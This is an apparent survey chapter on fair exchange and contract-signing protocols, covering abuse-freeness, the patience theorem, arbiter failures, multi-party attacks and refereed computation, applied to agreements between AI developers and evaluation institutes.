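The 1998 scheme takes more computation than a private contract signature. Most of the work is exponentiation, or raising a large number to a large power. To limit the chance of successful cheating to $2^{-k}$, the 1998 scheme needs $2k + 4$ exponentiations each from the prover and the verifier. That is 84 each for $k = 40$, about one chance in a trillion, and 164 each for $k = 80$. A private contract signature needs 32 from each side at any security level. Methods that compute many powers at once save more work in the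 1998 scheme, but Garay and colleagues still found that it took noticeably more computation.

The newer, more efficient scheme works only with signatures of one particular form, while the 1998 protocol can exchange RSA, Schnorr and other signatures. Efficiency matters little for a single AI evaluation, so a developer and an institute would choose the newer scheme for its protection against on-line attacks. It would protect a signed agreement or a joint statement of results, but not the test questions or the model's responses, which are not signatures.

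### The four-message protocol

Alice and Bob agree on the contract, on the arbiter and on who goes first. If Alice does, they exchange these messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her private contract signature. If it is invalid, Bob quits.
2. Bob sends Alice his own private contract signature. If it is missing or invalid, Alice asks the arbiter to abort.
3. Alice converts her promise into an ordinary signature and sends it. If Bob doesn't receive it, he asks the arbiter to resolve.
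4. Bob converts his promise and sends the result. If Alice doesn't receive it, she asks the arbiter to resolve.

The arbiter keeps a record of each contract that somebody complains about, as in the 1998 protocol, and answers according to what has already happened:

- **Alice asks to abort.** She sends a signed request that names the contract and both parties. If nobody has resolved, the arbiter countersigns the request and returns it as a receipt. If Bob has resolved, Alice gets his ordinary signature instead.
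- **Bob asks to resolve.** He sends Alice's promise and his own ordinary signature. If Alice has aborted, he gets a copy of her receipt. If she has resolved, he gets the ordinary signature that she left with the arbiter. Otherwise the arbiter converts her promise for him and keeps his signature for her.
- **Alice asks to resolve.** She sends Bob's promise and her own ordinary signature, and the arbiter follows the same rules with the roles reversed.

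The abort receipt does not show whether Bob took part, because Alice can get one even if he never answered her. It also does not prove that there is no contract, because Alice could send Bob her ordinary signature in the third message and then abort, hoping to escape the deal later. Garay and colleagues therefore add a rule for disputes. If one party shows an abort receipt and the other shows ordinary signatures that both signers made themselves, the contract is valid, because Alice must have aborted after signing.

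The protocol is abuse-free because neither party has evidence that would convince Val until it is bound itself. The first message gives Bob a promise from Alice, and the second gives Alice a promise from Bob, but each recipient could have forged the promise it holds. The third message gives Bob an ordinary signature that he can show to anyone. By then he can no longer stop the contract, because Alice can have the arbiter convert his promise.

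The arbiter learns more from a complaint than in the 1998 protocol, because an abort request now contains the contract and the names of both parties. The signers could presumably send a hash of the contract instead of its text, but the arbiter would still see who they were.

Adding a third signer is surprisingly difficult. In the two-party protocol, only Alice can abort. With three signers in a row, it is unclear whether the middle one should be able to abort, and Garay and colleagues found it hard to keep the protocol both fair and abuse-free either way. In their solution, the signers send further promises, called "strong" and "superstrong", not to support an abort. The arbiter will overturn a recorded abort only for someone who presents a superstrong promise. An agreement between a developer and the institutes of two countries would need this more complicated kind of protocol.

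### Why patience gives the other side control

The private contract signature prevents Alice from proving that she controls the outcome, but she still controls it. After the second message she can either complete the contract or cancel it, and Bob finds out which only when she has decided. Chadha and colleagues proved in 2003 that no fair, optimistic and timely protocol can guarantee that neither side ever has this advantage if one of the parties is patient. A patient party waits for the other's reply before it contacts the arbiter, even when it is already entitled to complain.

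A party has an advantage if it has one strategy that ensures the exchange will go through and another that ensures it will not. Both strategies must work whatever the patient party does while it waits, so a strategy that works only if the party's message reaches the arbiter first does not count.

Call the patient party P and the other party Q. The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider a run in which nothing goes wrong and nobody contacts the arbiter. At the start, Q has no way to get P's signature without P's help. At the end, Q has the signature. There must be a first step that gives Q some chance of getting it, and P must take that step, because Q cannot create the chance on its own.
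2. Look at the moment just before this step. Since the protocol is timely, Q can bring the exchange to a fair end even if P does nothing more. Q cannot yet get P's signature without P, so the only fair end Q can force is a cancellation.
3. P now takes the step. P does this by sending a message to Q and sends nothing to the arbiter. Q can ignore the message, so Q can still do whatever would have led to a cancellation before.
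4. P waits for a reply and stays away from the arbiter, which leaves Q's route to a cancellation open.
5. Q can also carry on with the protocol as normal. P will cooperate, and Q will get P's signature.

After step 3, then, Q can choose either outcome.

In the protocol of Garay and colleagues, if Bob is patient, Alice gains the advantage when he sends his private contract signature in the second message. She could already abort, and now she can instead continue, with a chance of getting his signature. If Alice is patient, Bob gains the advantage as soon as he receives her promise in the first message. He can take it to the arbiter whenever he likes, or do nothing and leave Alice without a contract. Chadha and colleagues stress that the advantage does not come simply from moving second, because the patient party is at a disadvantage in either role.

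The proof shows that the patient signer gives the other one control at some point, but not how long that control lasts. In the conference paper, Chadha and colleagues claimed that the amount of control given away is proportional to how far the protocol lets the signers avoid the arbiter. In the longer journal version, they claim only that such a point exists.

In the conference version of the model, Q also decides when P's timers run out, so P waits exactly as long as Q wants. This is an extreme assumption about patience, because real people give up at a time that the other side can only guess. The model covers a single exchange and treats every computation as either feasible or infeasible. The theorem may not cover protocols that depend essentially on chance.

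### The stockbroker

Chadha and colleagues use online share trading to illustrate the disadvantage of waiting for the other party. A broker sends a customer a signed commitment to sell shares at a stated price, and the customer replies with a commitment to buy. If the customer doesn't reply, the broker can cancel through the arbiter. The customer could ask the arbiter to complete the trade at once, but he waits for the broker's next message to avoid the arbiter's fee and the delay. Meanwhile, he cannot use the money for anything else.

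Suppose the deal is for 1,000 shares at $50 each, and the broker doesn't own the shares yet. While the customer waits, the broker looks for a seller. If she finds the shares at $49, she completes the trade and makes $1,000. If the cheapest seller wants $51, she falsely tells the arbiter that the customer never replied, and avoids losing $1,000. The customer has in effect given her a free option to sell at $50. The longer he waits, the more valuable this option becomes.

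An abuse-free protocol would not stop her, because she doesn't need to prove anything to anyone. The protocol would only prevent her from using the customer's commitment as evidence when she bargains with someone else.

The customer can limit the damage by waiting less time before complaining to the arbiter. He can also vary how long he waits, so that the broker can't tell how much time she has to find a seller. If she waits too long, he will complete the trade through the arbiter and she will have to deliver the shares at a loss. But a customer who always complains quickly sends more trades to the arbiter, which optimistic protocols are designed to avoid.

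The same trade-off would apply to model evaluations. If an institute waits a week for a developer's final signature, the developer has a week to find out, for example, how a rival's model scored before deciding whether to sign. Overloading the arbiter would be less of a concern than in share trading, because even a busy institute carries out far fewer evaluations than a broker carries out trades, so waiting times could be short. The main drawback of extra complaints would be what the arbiter learned from them.

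Even complete impatience does not always make a protocol balanced. Earlier models handled messages one at a time, but Kähler and colleagues allowed an abort request and a resolve request to reach the arbiter at the same moment, so the arbiter needs a rule for ties. A rule that favors the abort request can give the party that goes first control over the other, and a rule that favors the resolve request can do the reverse. This is true of the 1998 contract protocol and the 1999 protocol, even when nobody can delay a message to the arbiter.

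*On Defendability of Security Properties* (2014) describes the 1998 contract protocol as balanced if neither signer can drop or delay the other's messages to the arbiter. The two findings differ because they treat ties differently. In practice a tie lasts only an instant, whereas a patient party can leave the other in control for days. Delayed messages are a more serious problem, because a party that can delay its opponent's complaint can keep control for as long as the delay lasts.

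### Why abuse-freeness is the most that can be had

A protocol can avoid the theorem only by giving up fairness, optimism or timeliness. Without fairness, it fails at its purpose. If it isn't optimistic, the arbiter has to take part in every exchange. Without timeliness, a party may have to wait indefinitely, as in Boyd and Foo's payment scheme. Chadha and colleagues conclude that a protocol that keeps all three properties can at most prevent the party with the advantage from proving that it has one.

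Under their test for proof, an outsider knows something only if it is true in every run of the protocol that fits what the outsider has seen. A protocol fails the test if a party with an advantage can show an outsider that the other party is taking part. This counts as abuse even if the outsider cannot tell how far the exchange has gone. They chose a strict test to make the protocol as safe as possible for a patient participant.

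Cryptography can only remove the evidence that the protocol itself creates. Emails, witnesses or a press release may still reveal the same information. When a developer and an institute have announced a test publicly, as Google DeepMind did in August 2026, a regulator elsewhere doesn't need a signature to know that the institute is involved, though it would still have to guess whether the institute had committed to a particular statement. Private contract signatures are more useful for agreements that both sides have kept secret.

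### Parties that will not harm themselves

The results so far assume that a cheat will do anything the protocol and the mathematics allow. If cheats avoid harming themselves, some exchanges may need less from an arbiter, or no arbiter.

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) presents a blockchain escrow contract for buying physical goods and services. In a dispute, each party bets money that it can convince an arbiter of its honesty. Schwartzbach proved that honesty is a secure strategy, by a demanding game-theoretic standard, if and only if the arbiter is biased towards honest parties. Under a weaker notion of security, a coin toss can replace the arbiter. These arbiters face a harder question than those who handle signatures, because they have to judge who behaved honestly. An adjudicator would face a similar question if a developer claimed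 that an institute had done its tests badly.

Betting deters people who want to gain money, but some may want to harm a rival even when they gain nothing. In *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024) assume that participants will gladly harm others, alone or in groups, as long as they do not suffer for it themselves. A protocol is then safe if no group can wrong another participant without also wronging one of its own members. They show that this is equivalent to a game-theoretic condition they call a strong secure equilibrium.

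This assumption does not help two parties who make a single exchange, because either can still harm the other without losing anything, by receiving the other's item and keeping its own. They still have no safe protocol without an arbiter.

Three parties who go on exchanging items forever, however, can manage without an arbiter, even though none of them trusts the others. Brice and colleagues describe Alice, Bob and Charlie, who take turns acting as the go-between for the other two. If Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, Bob stops trading with both of them. Alice has gained an item, but Charlie has gained nothing and has lost all his future exchanges with Bob, so he has no reason to help her.

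The arrangement depends on Charlie always having future exchanges to lose. If he knew that the current exchange was the last, Bob could not punish him. Three national institutes that regularly tested models for one another might expect enough future exchanges to keep them honest. But a test that decided whether a country's most important model could be released might matter more to Charlie than all of those exchanges.

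The model also assumes that messages may be slow but always arrive, that the parties can take only a limited variety of actions, and that everyone can see everything that has happened. Real protocols hide information, but Brice and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a cheat who lacks information might still guess correctly, and that a protocol's safety should not depend on the cheat guessing wrong.

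In most of the 2024 work's examples, a party is wronged if it gives up its item and never receives the other's. By this definition, a stockbroker who keeps a customer waiting and then cancels has not wronged him. The 2024 work therefore does not overturn the 2003 theorem. It addresses whether parties can do without an arbiter, whereas the theorem concerns what a patient party gives away when there is one. Users of the framework can define harm differently and could try to include late cancellation, but they would then have to find a protocol that meets the stricter demand.

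A government may accept some harm to itself to hurt a rival, which the basic assumption rules out. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, shows how to include such a participant by treating it as one that nothing can harm, so that it will join any attack. A fully trusted arbiter is the opposite case, because it counts itself as harmed whenever anyone else is. A treaty designer could use these two settings to check whether an exchange remains safe if a particular state stops caring about its own losses.

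Bribes are a further difficulty, because Charlie might still help Alice if she paid him more than his future exchanges with Bob were worth. *4-Swap* (2025) includes bribery in its analysis of atomic swaps, exchanges of cryptocurrency in which either both transfers happen or neither does. The game has three self-interested players, the two traders and a miner who decides which transactions enter the blockchain. The miner can take money to keep a transaction out, much as a network operator could take money to block a complaint to an arbiter. In this analysis, the traders' behaviour and payoffs stay the same when there are many miners instead of one.

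This result again depends on perfect information, because each player has to know the others' best moves. With cryptocurrency, the players can work these out because the sums at stake are visible. A testing institute usually cannot know what a favourable score or another month of delay is worth to a developer, so it would struggle to calculate how large a bribe the developer would pay.

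## 2000 to 2010: arbiters that err or collude, and exchanges of computed results

The 1998 and 1999 protocols need an arbiter that follows its rules and keeps what the parties send it confidential. An arbiter might fail to do this because someone has bribed it or because its staff are careless with a file. Between 2000 and 2010, several groups worked out what happens when an arbiter fails in these ways. They also found faults that appear even with an honest arbiter when it has more signers or customers than the designers had considered.

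### Searching every order of events

A contract-signing protocol has only four messages, but either party can stop after any of them, and requests to abort and to resolve can reach the arbiter in any order, so someone checking by hand easily misses a case. Shmatikov and Mitchell, in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* (2000), therefore used a program called Murphi. The user describes a protocol as a set of variables with starting values and rules for how they may change, including what a dishonest party may do. Murphi then checks every state the rules allow against a condition such as fairness, and keeps a table of the states it has visited so that it doesn't repeat them.

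In the 1998 contract protocol, the parties exchange promises and then reveal the secret numbers behind them. The analysis found two attacks on this protocol, and the arbiter behaves correctly in both.

One attack leaves the parties with contracts that don't match. B sends its promise, receives A's secret number, $R_A$, and stops responding. A complains to the arbiter, which signs the two promises as a replacement contract. Meanwhile, B writes a second promise, containing the hash of a different number, $Q_B$, and combines it with A's promise and $R_A$. Both parties now hold a valid contract for the same text, but B's promise in A's copy differs from the one in B's copy.

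The other attack is a replay. An outsider who recorded A's promise and $R_A$ during an old exchange sends the promise to B again. B answers with a new promise, receives the old $R_A$ and reveals its own number. B is now committed to the old contract a second time, although A took no part. If the contract was an order for goods, B might deliver them twice.

A single change stops both attacks. In the third message, A signs $R_A$ together with the hash from B's promise instead of only revealing $R_A$. A's signature then matches only that promise, so B can't substitute another one. Replaying a recording also fails, because B picks a new number each time.

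### An arbiter that leaks a signature

Shmatikov and Mitchell also examined the abuse-free protocol of Garay and colleagues in *Finite-state analysis of two contract signing protocols* (2002), and reported that a negligent or corrupt arbiter can make it unfair or open to abuse. They showed that a cheated party could not hold the arbiter to account, although the designers had intended this to be possible.

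The weak point is the resolve request, in which Bob asks the arbiter to complete the contract and sends it Alice's promise and his own ordinary signature. If Alice has already aborted, the arbiter correctly sends Bob a copy of her abort receipt, but it still has his signature. If it passes the signature to Alice, or if she gets it from a badly protected file, she can add her own and hold a complete contract, while Bob has only the abort receipt. Alice can then choose whether to use the contract, and she can prove to a rival buyer that she has this choice by showing him Bob's signature.

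Bob cannot prove what the arbiter did, because an ordinary signature looks the same whether he or the arbiter sent it to Alice. She can claim that Bob sent it himself in the fourth message. The protocol's dispute rule helps her, since two signatures that the signers made themselves override an abort receipt.

The leak does no harm if Bob sends the arbiter his private contract signature instead of an ordinary one, because Alice already has the private signature from the second message and it convinces nobody else. A corrupt arbiter could still convert it for her. But in the version of the scheme that shows who did the conversion, Bob could use the converted signature and his abort receipt to show that the arbiter had both cancelled and completed the same contract.

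### Recognisable and invisible rulings

Shmatikov and Mitchell define accountability as an honest party's ability to prove that the arbiter misbehaved. Their example is an escrow service that pays the buyer's money to the seller of a house but doesn't give the buyer the deed. The buyer should be able to prove to a judge that the service cheated.

The 1998 contract protocol achieves this by making the arbiter's rulings recognisable. The arbiter completes a contract by signing the two promises, and cancels it by signing the abort request. If it does both, the two signatures together prove that it misbehaved. The cheated party may have to wait for this proof, because the contradiction appears only when the other side produces its contract. The proof also doesn't undo the damage, and it is of little use unless some authority can punish the arbiter.

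Many protocols instead make the arbiter's rulings invisible. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* (Dodis, Lee and Yum, 2007) even includes this property, which it calls "ambiguity", in its definition of optimistic fair exchange. Ambiguity means that nobody can feasibly tell a signature the arbiter completed from one the signer completed. With RSA signatures, for example, the 1998 protocol with verifiable encryption gives the complainant the signer's own signature, so nobody who sees the document later learns that there was a complaint.

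The drawback is that Alice may hold an abort receipt, see her completed signature in circulation, and be unable to show that the arbiter, and not she, released it.

Dodis and colleagues also limit the power of an invisible arbiter, which must not be able to produce Alice's signature on a message unless she has issued a partial signature, or promise, for that message. They point out that the formal definition of 1998 left out dishonest arbiters, so a scheme in which the arbiter held every user's private key could have satisfied it. One published protocol had already given the arbiter similar power by accident. Dodis and Reyzin, in *Breaking and Repairing Optimistic Fair Exchange from PODC 2003*, showed that an arbiter following that protocol's rules could work out a signer's secret key from what it received at registration.

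Two companies that sign a joint statement of a test score might prefer invisible rulings, because a visible one would show every reader that the arbiter had to step in, which looks like somebody's fault even when a network failure was the cause. For two governments that each suspect the arbiter of favouring the other, visible rulings seem well worth this embarrassment.

### Why more signers cause more trouble

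The three-party protocol of 1999 lets the arbiter overturn an abort it has already granted. In the same year, Garay and MacKenzie extended the method to any number of signers. In their protocol, the signers exchange promises in the form of private contract signatures marked with rising levels, and send ordinary signatures only after the last level. A request to resolve includes promises from all the other signers, and the arbiter can tell from their levels how far the signing has gone.

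The arbiter must be able to overturn an abort it has granted. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are signing a contract, and Bob obtains an abort receipt but continues with the protocol. Alice completes every level and sends out her ordinary signature, but Bob doesn't return his. If the arbiter upheld his abort, the others would have her signature and she would never get his. But if Bob was honest and stopped after aborting, overturning his abort would bind him to a contract he believes was cancelled. The arbiter has to distinguish these cases using only the promises.

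Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov (2005), in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing*, checked the rules for this with Mocha, a program that treats a protocol as a game and looks for strategies that work whatever the other players do. Their model covered a single signing and left out the details of the cryptography, because the number of states would otherwise have become too large. They found the following:

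| Signers | Dishonest signers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Three | A dishonest signer can get the honest signer's signature while the honest signer finishes with nothing. |
| Four | Two | One honest signer can finish with every signature and the other with none. |
| Four | One | The search found no problem. |
| Three | Up to two | Fairness holds, but there is a flaw in abuse-freeness that is easy to correct. |

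With two dishonest signers the cheats themselves gain no advantage, but the outcome is still unfair to the honest signer who finishes with none.

A small correction could not restore fairness for four signers, so Chadha and colleagues replaced the arbiter's rules for aborting and resolving. They checked the new rules with Mocha and found no fault. They also found none in a rival protocol by Baum-Waidner and Waidner, and they think this is mainly because that protocol overturns aborts correctly.

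In each numbered round of the rival protocol, everyone sends a signed promise. Suppose Carol complains in round 1 and gets an abort. If Alice complains in round 2, she has only Carol's promise from round 1, which Carol may have sent before complaining, so the arbiter upholds the abort. If Alice complains in round 3, she can include Carol's promise from round 2. Carol should not have sent that promise after complaining, so the arbiter knows she cheated and overturns the abort. The arbiter here uses evidence of misconduct, whereas a complaint in the two-party protocols never has to show that anyone broke the rules. However, the promises are ordinary signatures, so a signer could show them to outsiders.

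The repaired Garay–MacKenzie protocol was also unfair. *Generalizing Multi-party Contract Signing* (Mauw and Radomirović, 2015) reports that Mukhamedov and Ryan found that it fails with more than five signers. In their attack, called abort chaining, dishonest signers complain to the arbiter one after another. Each complaint gives the arbiter a reason to keep the abort in force, until it also turns away an honest signer whose signature the others already have. Mukhamedov and Ryan designed a replacement and proved it fair by hand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then checked the replacement with Mocha for up to five signers and found no flaws.

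An exhaustive search only covers the number of signers in the model, so a search with five would have missed the fault that appears with six. Mauw and Radomirović provided a general test by proving that any protocol in a broad class is fair if and only if it allows no abort-chaining sequence, and they wrote a program that checks this condition. An agreement between a developer and five national institutes would have six signers. They would do better to use a protocol with a general proof, or to sign separate agreements in pairs if they can accept that only some may go through.

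### Many users under one arbiter

An arbiter that protects one pair of users may fail when it serves many. Dodis and colleagues proved this by constructing a fair exchange scheme that is secure with one signer and showing that it can be broken when there are two. The result is surprising because ordinary encryption and signature schemes that are secure for one user remain secure for many.

In their scheme, the arbiter publishes a function $f$ that anyone can compute but only the arbiter can reverse. To promise a signature on a message, Alice picks a random number $r$, computes $y = f(r)$, and signs the message together with $y$. Her full signature is the same thing with $r$ added. If she refuses to reveal $r$, the arbiter can compute it from $y$. Bob and his friend Eve can cheat her as follows:

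1. Alice gives Bob her promise, which contains $y$.
2. Bob signs an unrelated message of his own together with the same $y$ and gives this promise to Eve. He doesn't need to know $r$.
3. Eve complains to the arbiter that Bob won't complete his signature.
4. The arbiter checks Bob's promise, which is genuine, and gives Eve $r$.
5. Eve passes $r$ to Bob, who completes Alice's signature without having given her anything.

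With the small RSA numbers used earlier, where $f(r)$ is the remainder of $r^3$ after division by 33, Alice might pick 16 and publish 4. Bob copies the 4, and the arbiter tells Eve that the answer is 16.

The arbiter has followed its rules. It could demand proof that Eve kept her side of the deal with Bob, but Bob would gladly help her supply it. Putting the signer's name in each message doesn't help either, because Bob truthfully puts his own name in his messages.

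Dodis and colleagues stress that this does not make earlier protocols insecure. They believe that the 1998 protocol is safe with many users, and they prove that the general method of encrypting a signature for the arbiter is sound if the encryption and the proofs meet strict conditions. They also give a stronger definition, in which the attacker may control every user except Alice and have the arbiter resolve any promise except hers on the message under attack. One scheme that satisfies it adds a proof to Alice's ordinary signature. The proof shows that whoever made it knows either Alice's private key or the arbiter's signature on the same message, so a ruling on Bob's message can't be used to complete hers. Users don't have to register with the arbiter, so it need not be involved until the first complaint.

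An adjudicator for model evaluations would serve many developers and institutes, some with common owners or allied governments. Two of these parties could stage a dispute to get the adjudicator to open a sealed file that they had copied from a third. The protocol therefore has to tie each sealed file to its owner and to one exchange, as the 1998 protocol does with labels. Proving that a complainant has kept its side of the bargain is harder, and Dodis and colleagues leave the method to each application.

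### Dividing the trust among several arbiters

The parties could appoint several arbiters and trust that most are honest, instead of trusting just one. Each party splits its secret into shares, encrypts each share for a different arbiter, and proves to the other party that the shares are genuine. A complainant then needs help from, say, any three of five arbiters.

Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) that this fails if the arbiters neither communicate nor use deadlines. Suppose Alice has bribed one of the five. She asks two honest arbiters to cancel the exchange, and asks the bribed one and the other two honest arbiters to complete it. She gets three shares, which is enough for Bob's item. When Bob complains, the bribed arbiter and the two that cancelled refuse to help him, so he gets only two shares.

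Letting Bob succeed with two shares would solve this case, but Bob might be the cheat. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the number of arbiters that Alice and Bob each need, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the number that each could corrupt. Bob is safe from Alice only if

$$t_B \le t_A - f_A,$$

and Alice is safe from Bob only if

$$t_A \le t_B - f_B.$$

Together these give $f_A + f_B \le 0$, so every arbiter has to be honest. Five arbiters are then worse than one, because corrupting any one of them is enough to make the exchange unfair. Taking away Bob's right to abort doesn't help, since he can achieve the same effect by delaying some of Alice's abort requests.

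Deadlines make a solution possible. In a protocol that Avoine and Vaudenay published in 2004, Alice sends Bob encrypted shares of her item, Bob sends his item, and Alice sends hers. If she doesn't, Bob has until the deadline to collect enough shares from the arbiters. Each honest arbiter demands Bob's item before releasing a share and forwards the item to Alice, so she needs only one of the arbiters he contacts to be honest. With seven arbiters, of whom Bob needs four, the exchange stays fair even if either party has corrupted three. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved that no protocol of this type can tolerate more. Avoine and Vaudenay's protocol requires roughly synchronised clocks and has the usual weaknesses of a time limit.

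The alternative is for the arbiters to confer and agree on a single ruling. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya consider this burdensome because the number of messages grows at least with the square of the number of arbiters, but they had in mind networks of strangers' computers. The burden would be trivial for a panel of seven national bodies that hears a few complaints a year, so such a panel should agree on each complaint before any member acts on it.

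### When the item is the result of a computation

In the exchanges described so far, each party has its item before the exchange begins. But a developer and an institute may want something neither has yet, the score from applying the marking key to the model's responses. If they exchanged the key and the responses, they could compute the score, but the developer would then have the key even if everyone behaved well.

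Secure two-party computation avoids this. Andrew Yao showed in the 1980s how two parties can compute a function of their private inputs so that each learns the result and nothing else about the other's input. But one party usually learns the result first and can then stop before the other learns it. Cachin and Camenisch (2000), in *Optimistic Fair Secure Computation*, used an offline arbiter to make such computations fair.

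A simplified construction shows what the arbiter has to do. Before the computation, the developer picks a random mask $a$ and the institute picks a random mask $b$. The joint computation of the score $s$ gives the institute only $s + a$ and the developer only $s + b$, with all sums taken as remainders after division by 1,000. If the score is 37, $a$ is 812 and $b$ is 455, the institute sees 849 and the developer sees 492. Neither number reveals anything about the score, so a party that quits at this stage does no harm. The parties then exchange masks with an optimistic protocol like that of 1998, and each subtracts the other's mask to get 37.

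Checking the item becomes harder because nobody knows in advance what the score should be, whereas a buyer can check an airline ticket against its description. The developer could use 812 as its mask in the computation but encrypt 300 for the arbiter, which would leave the institute with a wrong score of 549. Each party must therefore commit to its mask at the start and prove that the same number went into both the computation and the encrypted package. General methods can prove almost any such statement but are slow, so Cachin and Camenisch designed more efficient proofs for this purpose.

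The arbiter's job hardly changes. It must be able to decrypt a mask and remember whether it has cancelled or completed the exchange. It doesn't need to repeat the computation or know what the parties were computing. From a complaint it learns a random number and that something went wrong. If it colludes with the developer, the developer can learn the score while the institute doesn't. Even then, they cannot recover the marking key, because the arbiter never receives it in any form. This is much better than an exchange of files, in which an arbiter might be able to unlock the key.

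The score can still reveal a little about the inputs. An institute could write a marking key just to extract part of a response. A score from 0 to 500 carries less than nine bits of information, so one test reveals very little, but the developer would want to limit how many tests the institute can run on the same responses.

Kılınç and Küpçü (2015), in *Optimally Efficient Multi-Party Fair Exchange and Fair Secure Multi-Party Computation*, study computations among more than two parties. Pinkas, in *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation*, has the two sides release their results gradually instead of using a third party. His method uses timed commitments, which are sealed values that the recipient can force open with a long calculation if the other side disappears.

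None of these protocols can detect false inputs. A developer could enter harmless responses that its model never gave, and the computation would still produce a low score. Ruling this out would separately require signed responses or an attested enclave. Secure computation also takes far more processing than doing the same calculation openly, which matters if the marking requires a large language model. If the parties can let a judge see part of the work, it takes much less computation for one of them to do the whole calculation and the judge to check only the step they disagree about.

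## 2011 to 2026: judges that check only the disputed step

Suppose the developer and the institute have completed their exchange, and both now hold the 500 responses and the marking key. Each runs the same marking program, which takes about a billion steps. The developer announces 37 dangerous responses and the institute announces 52. Both sides started from the same files and ended with different scores, so there must be a first step at which their computations differ. A judge only has to find that step and rerun it, rather than the whole program.

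*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) built a general method called refereed delegation on this observation. A client with a weak computer hires several cloud servers to do the same job. The client is certain to get the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, and doesn't need to know which one.

### Halving the disagreement

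The state of a program at a given step is everything in the computer's memory and registers. Each party can reduce a state to a short hash. The judge asks both parties for the hash of the state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The judge then repeats this at the midpoint of the half in dispute.

Suppose the marking program takes $2^{30}$ (1,073,741,824) steps and the developer's computer goes wrong at step 700,000,000. The hashes match at step 536,870,912, differ at step 805,306,368 and match at step 671,088,640. These three comparisons leave about 134 million steps in dispute. Twenty comparisons leave 1,024 steps, and thirty leave one. A program with twice as many steps needs only one more comparison.

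To rerun the last step, the judge needs only the few numbers that the instruction uses from memory, which could be many gigabytes in total. The parties therefore hash the memory as a tree. They hash small pieces of it, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. A party can then prove that a piece belongs to the agreed state by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree with 27 levels that covers 4 GB in 32-byte pieces. With 32-byte hashes, each proof takes 864 bytes.

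Canetti and colleagues built Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. The method has two weaknesses that matter more between hostile parties than between cloud servers. If both parties announce false scores, the judge can expose one score and still accept the other. The judge must also set a deadline for each answer, because a party that is about to lose would otherwise never reply. Deadlines bring back the problem with time-outs, since anyone who can block a party's connection can make that party lose.

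Fewer rounds make this less likely. If the parties split the disputed stretch into 1,024 parts each time instead of two, three rounds are enough for the billion steps, though each round requires more hashes.

### A smart contract in the arbiter's place

A smart contract is a program that all the computers in a blockchain network run, and it can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Liu and colleagues used one to keep the arbiter's records. In *FairSwap* (2018), Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust had the contract judge disputes as well. Computing on a blockchain is very expensive, so the contract has to judge with little computation. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and Conway and colleagues note that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of whole numbers would cost over 3 billion gas, far more than an Ethereum block allows.

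FairSwap handles the sale of a file. The buyer and seller first agree on a check that the file must pass, written as a long series of elementary operations. The sale then goes as follows:

1. The seller runs the check and encrypts the file and every intermediate result with one key. The seller sends all of this to the buyer, and gives the contract the roots of the hash trees and a commitment to the key.
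2. The buyer pays the price into the contract.
3. The seller reveals the key to the contract.
4. The buyer decrypts the file and repeats the check. If the file fails, the buyer complains and gets a refund. If the buyer confirms or says nothing before a deadline, the seller gets the money.

A complaint points to one operation whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. It contains the operation's description, its encrypted inputs and output, and proofs that they all belong to the trees registered at the start. The contract decrypts these values and repeats the operation. The two sides don't need to search for the disputed step by repeated halving, because the buyer already has every intermediate result. For a check with about a million operations, each proof contains 20 hashes, so the four proofs for an operation with two inputs take about 2.5 KB.

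Sending every intermediate result is wasteful when nobody complains, so *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) lets the seller send only the encrypted file. If there is a dispute, the buyer gets the intermediate results interactively.

Even so, the contract takes part in every sale because it has to hold the money, though it judges only when there is a dispute. *Fast, Favorable, and Fair Blockchain-based Exchange of Digital Goods using State Channels* says that transaction fees and the wait for new blocks make such protocols expensive and slow. One party can also start exchanges just to make the other pay fees. In *Sponsored Fair Exchange*, Vaudenay (2026) proposes that sponsors cover the contract's costs, so that a cancelled exchange costs the two parties nothing.

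The contract can restore fairness because one of the items is money, which it can hold and return. If both items were files, it could only fine the side that cheated.

FairSwap also protects confidentiality poorly. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proxy Re-encryption based Fair Trade Protocol for Digital Goods Transactions* that the seller has to disclose the key to the contract in every sale, and what a contract receives is normally public. Anyone who has copied the encrypted file can then read it. If the buyer complains, a little more information becomes public. *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* shows that such leaks also affect fairness when the item is confidential. For example, a buyer who paid for a secret has not received what was promised if part of it is now public.

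The agreed check usually just compares the file's hash with a published one. Ersoy, Genç and colleagues, in *Practical Exchange for Unique Digital Goods*, object that the buyer must then trust whoever supplied the published hash. Many people can confirm the hash of a well-known film, but only the institute can confirm the hash of its unpublished marking key.

### When honest computers disagree

Halving works only if two honest parties always get exactly the same result. Neural networks don't meet this condition, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds to 1.00, and then repeats the step, ending at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors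 (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

The differences are tiny but can change the outcome. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares runs of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules such as proteins, on three kinds of processor. The top-ranked prediction could differ between processors even when the runs used the same seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices.

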